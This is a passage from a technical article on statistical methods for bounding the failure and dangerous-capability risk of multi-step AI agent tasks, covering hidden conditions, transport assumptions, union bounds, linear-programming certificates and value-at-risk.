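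A hidden condition also makes the stated confidence level too high. Suppose it governs all four milestones in the earlier example, and an evaluator runs each of the forty tests in a fresh campaign. All forty fail $0.95^{40}$, or 13%, of the time. The evaluator would then report a risk of at most 1% when the true risk is 5%, an error the procedure should make less than 2.5% of the time. If all forty tests share one copy of the target, they all fail 95% of the time, and the evaluator makes the same error each time they do.

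The hidden condition makes the independent estimate too low for two attempts, but can make that estimate too high for a long campaign. In the two-milestone example, the true risk stays at 5% however long the agent keeps trying. If the attempts were independent and the agent kept its progress, it would have a 96% chance of completing both milestones within 100 attempts. The independent estimate first exceeds 5% at eight attempts.

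Without a limit that holds after every history, forty failures would support only a much weaker claim. Bishop and Povyakalo derive claims like this from component tests without assuming independence.

### Testing the transport assumption

If the agent never succeeds in these tests, that doesn't show whether the transport assumption holds. Here, the assumption is that the agent never does better from a state it reaches in real use than the tests indicate.

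Agents often do better from prepared states than from ones they create themselves. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) assembled 304 software bugs into 100 chains of related repairs and tested seven models, each with three ways of managing its context. The agents repaired 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers had already fixed the earlier ones correctly, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own repairs. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), leading models scored over 80% on isolated milestones but at most 38% in continuous work.

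That drop does not by itself show that tests from prepared states overestimate dangerous ability and are therefore cautious, because the 36.5% average includes repairs that followed earlier failures. An agent completes a chain only if every repair succeeds, and the share of complete chains fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. Multiplying the 36.5% average over a typical chain of three would predict only about 5%. For a dangerous task with required milestones, the relevant figure is the agent's success rate at each milestone after it has achieved the earlier ones.

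Agents can also do better from their own states than from prepared ones. The version of GPT-5.5 that summarized its earlier work completed 25 of the 100 chains on its own code and 23 from the prepared code. Jin and colleagues attribute such cases to useful context left by a correct repair. A difference of two chains could easily be chance, but a real effect in that direction would violate the transport assumption.

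Peng and colleagues propose a stage-by-stage comparison that would help to detect this. Let $q_i$ be the pass rate at stage $i$ from a prepared state, and $r_i$ the pass rate in ordinary runs that have passed all earlier stages. If every stage is required, then

$$\ln\frac{\text{predicted success rate}}{\text{observed success rate}} = \sum_i \ln\frac{q_i}{r_i}.$$

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities should check every term, because a single stage where $r_i$ exceeds $q_i$ violates the assumption even if the total is positive. The comparison needs many runs, however. If an agent passes each stage 30% of the time, only 27 of 1,000 runs reach the fourth. The prepared tests must also otherwise match the real task, since a prepared state may reveal the next step, clear a confusing history or give the agent extra time, and any of these can change the pass rate.

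Saving states that an agent has reached makes it possible to study the later stages with less effort. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, used saved states from household tasks in ALFWorld to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. They replayed the recorded actions to restore each state, checked that the prompt, observation and available actions matched, and let both versions continue from identical copies. All the copies were exactly two actions from success.

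They then tested whether results from one set of states carried over to another. Using the trained version for the end of a task helped more when it had also done the beginning. Completion rates from separately selected states, combined with how often each version reached such states, predicted most of this extra benefit. This is encouraging, but it concerns average rates within each type of task over the last two actions, so there could still be a few states from which an agent does much better.

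The same technique could help when the agent under test never gets past the first milestone. A stronger agent, or one with human help, could produce several realistic later states, and the evaluator could start the weaker agent from copies of them. If the weaker agent passes from some of these states but not from a tidy hand-made one, the tests that used the hand-made state have missed a source of risk.

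An evaluator can look for a hidden condition by testing successive milestones within one campaign without resetting the environment between them. In the 5% example, 59 campaigns would give a 95% chance that the condition holds in at least one. That campaign would show successes at both milestones, which independent 5% rates would produce in one campaign in 400. If the condition held in one campaign in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 3,000 campaigns for the same chance. Changing the target, account and prompt between campaigns prevents one shared setting from affecting every test.

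The evaluator can also try to raise the pass rate, such as by giving the agent notes from earlier failures or hints that a user might provide. If the rate rises, the limit should use the highest rate found, with an allowance for sampling error, because an average over different histories can hide the dangerous ones. Some complete runs should have no prescribed milestones, so that the evaluator can see whether agents find other routes.

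These tests can show that the transport assumption is false, but no finite number of them can confirm it for every history. Testing five kinds of starting state at each of four milestones, with ten runs from each, takes 200 runs. Even then, if all ten runs from one kind of state at one milestone fail, the 97.5% upper confidence bound on the pass rate from that state is 31%.

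## Whole-task bounds that do not assume independence

An evaluator who can't justify assuming that failures are independent can still put an upper limit on whole-task risk. How low that limit is depends on whether the available tests cover complete runs, single steps, or several steps in the same run.

### Testing complete runs

The most direct method is to run the whole task many times and count the failures. The results already include any dependence between the steps.

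If the true failure rate is $q$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit after a clean record is the rate at which that probability equals 5%:

$$q_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%. For any other confidence level $1-\alpha$, the 3 becomes $\ln(1/\alpha)$. If some runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson method applies the same reasoning to the binomial distribution. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.47%.

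Evaluators need far more runs to bound the rate of rare, severe failures. To support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs without a failure at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%. At 9.8 million tokens per run, as in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 30,000 runs would use almost 300 billion tokens. Nuclear engineers have tested on a similar scale. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that the Sizewell B reactor's emergency shutdown software went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

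The formula allows any dependence between steps within a run, but the runs themselves must be independent. Agent evaluations often violate this requirement by repeating the same tasks, whereas a reactor protection system resets after each test. Suppose 1,000 clean runs consist of ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the agent always fails on 2% of the tasks it meets in use. A sample of 100 tasks has a 13% chance of containing none that the agent fails, so the clean runs don't justify the 0.3% limit. If attempts at the same task always end the same way, the evaluator has only 100 observations, which support a limit of 3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to build the assessor's doubts about independence into a more cautious limit.

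*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also requires each kind of test case to occur with the same probability in testing as in operation.

Finally, the evaluator must fix the number of runs in advance. A team that checks after every run and stops when the results look good will report false limits more than 5% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a betting method that allows such checks. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the agent succeeds at most 99% of the time. With bets tuned to a true rate of 99.9%, each success multiplies the stake by 1.009 and each failure divides it by 10. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Without failures, the stake reaches 20 after 332 successes, compared with 299 in a test of fixed length. Each failure adds about 254 to the number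 of successes needed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues say that this method doesn't need independent runs, but without independence it tests only a narrow claim. A stake of 20 is evidence that the chance of success, given the earlier results, exceeded 99% at some point. It may be weak evidence about the average. In one of their examples, a single coin toss decides every run, so the average success rate is 50%, yet the method certifies a rate above 50% half the time.

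### Adding failure rates from correct states

If complete runs are too expensive, the evaluator can add up the failure rates of the steps. Every failed run of a series task has a first failing step, and all the work before that step was correct. Suppose that step $i$ fails with probability at most $p_i$ from every state that correct earlier work can leave. Then

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

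The last expression is the union bound. The middle one has the same form as the independence product, but here it follows from the chain rule and is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Instead of independence, it requires that each $p_i$ bound the failure probability from every correct entry state. The limit then holds regardless of which of those states real runs reach most often. It may not hold if each $p_i$ is only an average over prepared test states.

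*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves bounds of both kinds for an agent that checks each result and retries a step if the check rejects it. Let $r$ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and $w$ the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong, both from any correct state. With up to $R$ attempts at each of $N$ steps,

$$P(\text{all steps correct}) \ge \big[(1-r^R)(1-w)\big]^N.$$

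In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent has 100 steps and up to 12 attempts at each, with $r = 0.5$ and $w = 0.0002$. The bound then guarantees a success rate of at least 95.6%. Allowing more attempts makes the agent less likely to run out of them, but it can't remove errors that the check accepts. If $w$ were 0.001, no number of retries could raise the guarantee above 90.5%.

The factor $r^R$ also requires separate attempts from the same state to be independent. A tool outage that makes all twelve attempts fail would violate this condition unless $r$ accounted for it. The paper's experiments use different retry rules, so they don't test the guarantee.

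### Failure-free tests of the parts

The rates in a union bound come from tests, so they have sampling error. Bishop and Povyakalo handle this efficiently when no test has failed. They look for the sets of parts whose joint failure would make the whole system fail, and add up the clean tests within each set. If $N_{\min}$ is the smallest of these totals, then with confidence $1-\alpha$,

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N_{\min}}.$$

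With 3,000 clean tests split evenly between three different parts, the 95% limits are as follows:

| System | Tests that count | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Series task: any failure is enough | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Majority vote: two must fail | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Redundant design: all three must fail | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| Any system, tested whole 3,000 times | 3,000 | 0.10% |

In a redundant design, tests of every part count toward the limit on whole-task risk. If all three parts fail together on a share $Q$ of cases, each part fails on at least that share, so the probability that all 3,000 tests are clean is at most $(1-Q)^{3000}$. This holds for any dependence between the parts, but the resulting limit, about 0.1%, is no tighter than 3,000 clean tests of the whole system would give. An evaluator who multiplied three separate limits of 0.3% would report a risk of about 3 in 100 million, roughly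 37,000 times lower.

If each of the 20 steps in a series task passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the whole task's failure rate is 0.3%, the same as after 1,000 clean complete runs, provided that the test states match the real ones. Adding the 20 steps' separate limits of 0.3% would give 6%, which is higher than necessary because 20 steps with failure rates near those limits would be very unlikely to pass every test.

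An even split of tests isn't always best. Suppose a system fails if part 1 fails, or if parts 2 and 3 fail together. Splitting 3,000 tests evenly gives a limit of 0.3%, but running 1,500 on part 1 and 750 on each of the others gives 0.2%. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses linear programming to find good splits for more complicated systems. In its five-part example, the chosen plan leaves one part untested.

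Bishop and Povyakalo assume that identical copies of a program always fail together, which would lower the limit for a majority vote to 0.10%. Sampled calls to one language model can disagree, so the 0.15% in the table is the right limit for them. The tests of different parts must be independent of each other. If three reviewers examine the same 1,000 cases, an evaluator may be able to count only 1,000 tests, not 3,000.

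The method also gives a weaker limit from ten failures in ten tests at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues needed a cap on the pass rate after every possible history to get a limit of about 1 in 16,600. Without that cap, the forty failures still limit the chance of passing all four milestones in one trial to 8.8% at 97.5% confidence, if the prepared states don't lower the agent's pass rates and each test uses a fresh environment.

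### Using records of joint success

Sometimes an evaluator knows how often two or three steps succeed in the same run but has no runs that cover every step. Bhardwaj and colleagues use these frequencies to calculate a guaranteed minimum success rate for the whole task by linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity under linear constraints.

For $m$ steps there are $2^m$ patterns of success and failure, and the probability of each pattern is an unknown in the linear program. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each measured rate adds a constraint. For example, the probabilities of all patterns in which steps 1 and 2 both succeed must add up to the measured rate of joint success for that pair. The program then finds the lowest probability of complete success that satisfies every constraint. Some joint distribution always attains this minimum,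 so the same rates can't support a higher guarantee.

A three-step case is small enough to do by hand. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time and any two steps both succeed 85% of the time. Let $x$ be the unknown chance that all three succeed. The measured rates then determine the probability of every other pattern:

| Pattern | Probability |
|---|---:|
| All three succeed | $x$ |
| Two particular steps succeed and the third fails | $0.85 - x$ |
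| One particular step succeeds and the others fail | $x - 0.80$ |
| All three fail | $0.85 - x$ |

The third row, for instance, is $0.90 - x - 2(0.85 - x)$. No probability can be negative, so $x$ lies between 80% and 85%. The Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, which use only the separate rates, give a wider range of 70% to 90%. The independence product, 72.9%, is below the narrower range.

Measured rates have sampling error, so the certificate replaces each one with a Clopper-Pearson interval. It divides a 5% chance of error among the intervals so that all of them contain the true rates with at least 95% probability. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the set of rates allowed by these intervals a moment box. In the three-step case, with each of the six rates estimated from 1,000 runs, the guaranteed minimum falls from 80% to about 73%.

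They applied the method to 717 missions on which four copies of one model worked separately. With the rates for single agents and pairs, the guaranteed minimum chance that all four succeed was 24.55%. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.16%. Without sampling error, the rates for single agents and pairs would have limited the success rate to between 50.8% and 55.7%, and adding the rates for groups of three would have narrowed this to between 52.7% and 53.4%. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from sampling error, not from unknown dependence.

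All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of these missions. Because every mission included all four, the evaluator could count complete successes directly and report a 95% lower limit of about 0.5, well above 0.4116. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prefer direct counts when available, so the linear program is mainly useful when there are none.

In the simulations, the guarantee held in all 1,600 repetitions, including those where limits from a fitted Gaussian copula usually failed. Allowing for some dependence between missions, by treating the 717 missions as 478 independent ones, lowered the guaranteed minimum only slightly, from 0.4116 to 0.3847.

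The number of unknowns doubles with every step and reaches about a quadrillion at fifty steps, so an evaluator has to group a long task into a few stages.

### Bounding the size of a loss

A failure probability does not distinguish a lost file from a lost database unless the evaluator defines them as separate failures. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) bounds the size of the loss, using value-at-risk. The value-at-risk at level $b$ is the smallest loss that a run exceeds with probability at most $b$. If the 10% value-at-risk is an hour of repair work, at most one run in ten needs more than an hour.

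They define the loss of a run as the largest loss at any of its steps, which suits a safety limit but not costs that add up. The union bound then applies. If the evaluator divides the risk budget $b$ into shares $b_1, \dots, b_m$, one for each step,

$$\text{VaR}_b(\text{run}) \le \max_i \text{VaR}_{b_i}(\text{step } i).$$

Giving a larger share of the budget to the steps with larger losses usually lowers this limit. The BucketedVaR algorithm searches for a good division while choosing which agents to use. It divides the budget into equal units and works through the possible sequences of agents from the start of the task to the end. At each point, and for each amount of budget already used, it keeps the sequence with the lowest limit. It also saves the states in which that sequence's runs ended and starts the next agent from them, so that agent's losses reflect the work it would receive in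 the actual task.

Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm in four simulated environments with agents trained by reinforcement learning. It chose the same sequence as an exhaustive search each time. In one environment, where the loss was the time spent carrying a box, it put the 10% value-at-risk at 176 time steps, and direct measurement gave 175. In fresh runs, 90.9% of the losses were no higher than the algorithm's figure.

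The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. For an environment of 16 rooms, with 10,000 samples per estimate and 100 units of budget, the theorem allows 39 percentage points for sampling error at 95% confidence, so it guarantees only that at most 49% of runs exceed the supposed 10% value-at-risk.

The union bound holds under any dependence between losses, but dependence can make it needlessly high. If eight steps always have identical losses, dividing a 10% budget equally among them gives a limit that only 1.25% of runs exceed. One bad prompt could cause unsafe behaviour at every step, so losses that measure behaviour rather than task success aren't necessarily independent, as Shabadi and Alur argue they are. They also report reasonable estimates up to a "correlation level" of 0.5, which is the weight on a shared factor. The correlation between two losses is the square of that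 weight, 0.25.

Value-at-risk also does not measure how bad the worst runs are. An agent that destroys a database in 1% of runs can have the same 10% value-at-risk as one that never does. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst 10% of runs, would show the difference. BucketedVaR estimates it by averaging the value-at-risk over smaller budgets, but an evaluator still needs enough samples to observe rare disasters.

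### One task, several answers

Suppose an agent moves customer records to a new system in three stages: export, conversion and import. A stage fails if it causes more than an hour of repair work. Each stage fails in 20 of 1,000 separate tests. For each pair of stages, both succeed in 970 of 1,000 runs. The evaluator also has 1,000 complete runs, 35 of which contain a failure. Here is the chance of at least one failure according to each method:

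| Method | From the observed rates | 95% upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independence product | 5.9% | Not valid without independence |
| Stage rates alone, with the union bound | 2.0% to 6.0% | 9.5% |
| Stage and pair rates, with linear programming | 3.0% to 4.0% | 7.1% |
| Complete runs | 3.5% | 4.6% |

The stage tests give high upper limits because the limits allow for sampling error in several rates at once. If running a stage costs a third as much as running the whole task, the 3,000 stage tests cost the same as the 1,000 complete runs but give a limit twice as high.

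The value-at-risk method restates the union bound. With a 6% budget divided equally among three stages, each stage may exceed its limit 2% of the time. Given the observed rates, the 6% value-at-risk of the largest repair job is therefore at most an hour.

Bishop and Povyakalo's formula doesn't apply to these failures, because some tests failed. But if no test permanently lost a record, the stage tests and the complete runs each limit the chance of permanent loss to 0.3%. If permanent loss required all three stages to fail, the stage tests would support a limit of 0.1%.

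All the figures from stage tests depend on the starting states. If conversion fails 5% of the time on the files that export really produces, instead of the measured 2%, the union bound from the observed rates rises from 6% to 9%.

An evaluator with only the stage rates can also assume a range of values for $\beta$, the share of each stage's failures that come from a cause that breaks all three stages:

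| $\beta$ | At least one failure | All three fail, per million runs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5.9% | 8 |
| 1% | 5.8% | 208 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 2,000 |
| 50% | 4.0% | 10,000 |
| 90% | 2.4% | 18,000 |

For the three-stage task, varying $\beta$ over its whole range changes the estimated whole-task risk by a factor of about 2.5. If the three parts were instead reviewers of the same work, the last column would apply, and its figures differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

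The pair data narrow the range. Each pair of stages fails together in 1% of runs, which this model reproduces when $\beta$ is about 50%. But the linear program gives a range of zero to 1% for the chance that all three fail. It could be zero because the same pair rates could come from causes that each affect only two stages. An evaluator of a redundant design should report the 1% upper bound, plus an allowance for sampling error, unless there are data on all three stages together.

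### When the model, tools or tasks change

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the model versions, arrangement of agents and mix of tasks that were tested. A new model version can change every rate, so all the old limits no longer apply. None of these methods estimates how quickly an old limit becomes wrong.

Changing a tool affects the steps that use it, and also later steps if the change alters the files or messages they receive. Limits calculated from complete runs then no longer apply, and neither do joint-success rates that include an affected step. With the union bound, an evaluator can retest only the affected steps and keep the old failure rates for the others.

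A limit on the average failure rate across tasks may not hold if the mix of tasks changes, but a limit that holds separately for every type of task still does. Suppose an agent completes 900 refunds and 100 database repairs without failure, and real use has the same proportions. The limit on its average failure rate is 0.3%. If repairs later become half of the work, the limit rises to 1.5%, because the 100 failure-free repairs only show that repairs fail at most 3% of the time. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) provides a method for cases in which the test mix differs from real use.

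Fixing a bug also changes the system. After a failed test and a fix, the evaluator can keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume that the fix made no difference when deciding how many more tests to run. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that this rule is more conservative than discarding the earlier results and starting the count again.
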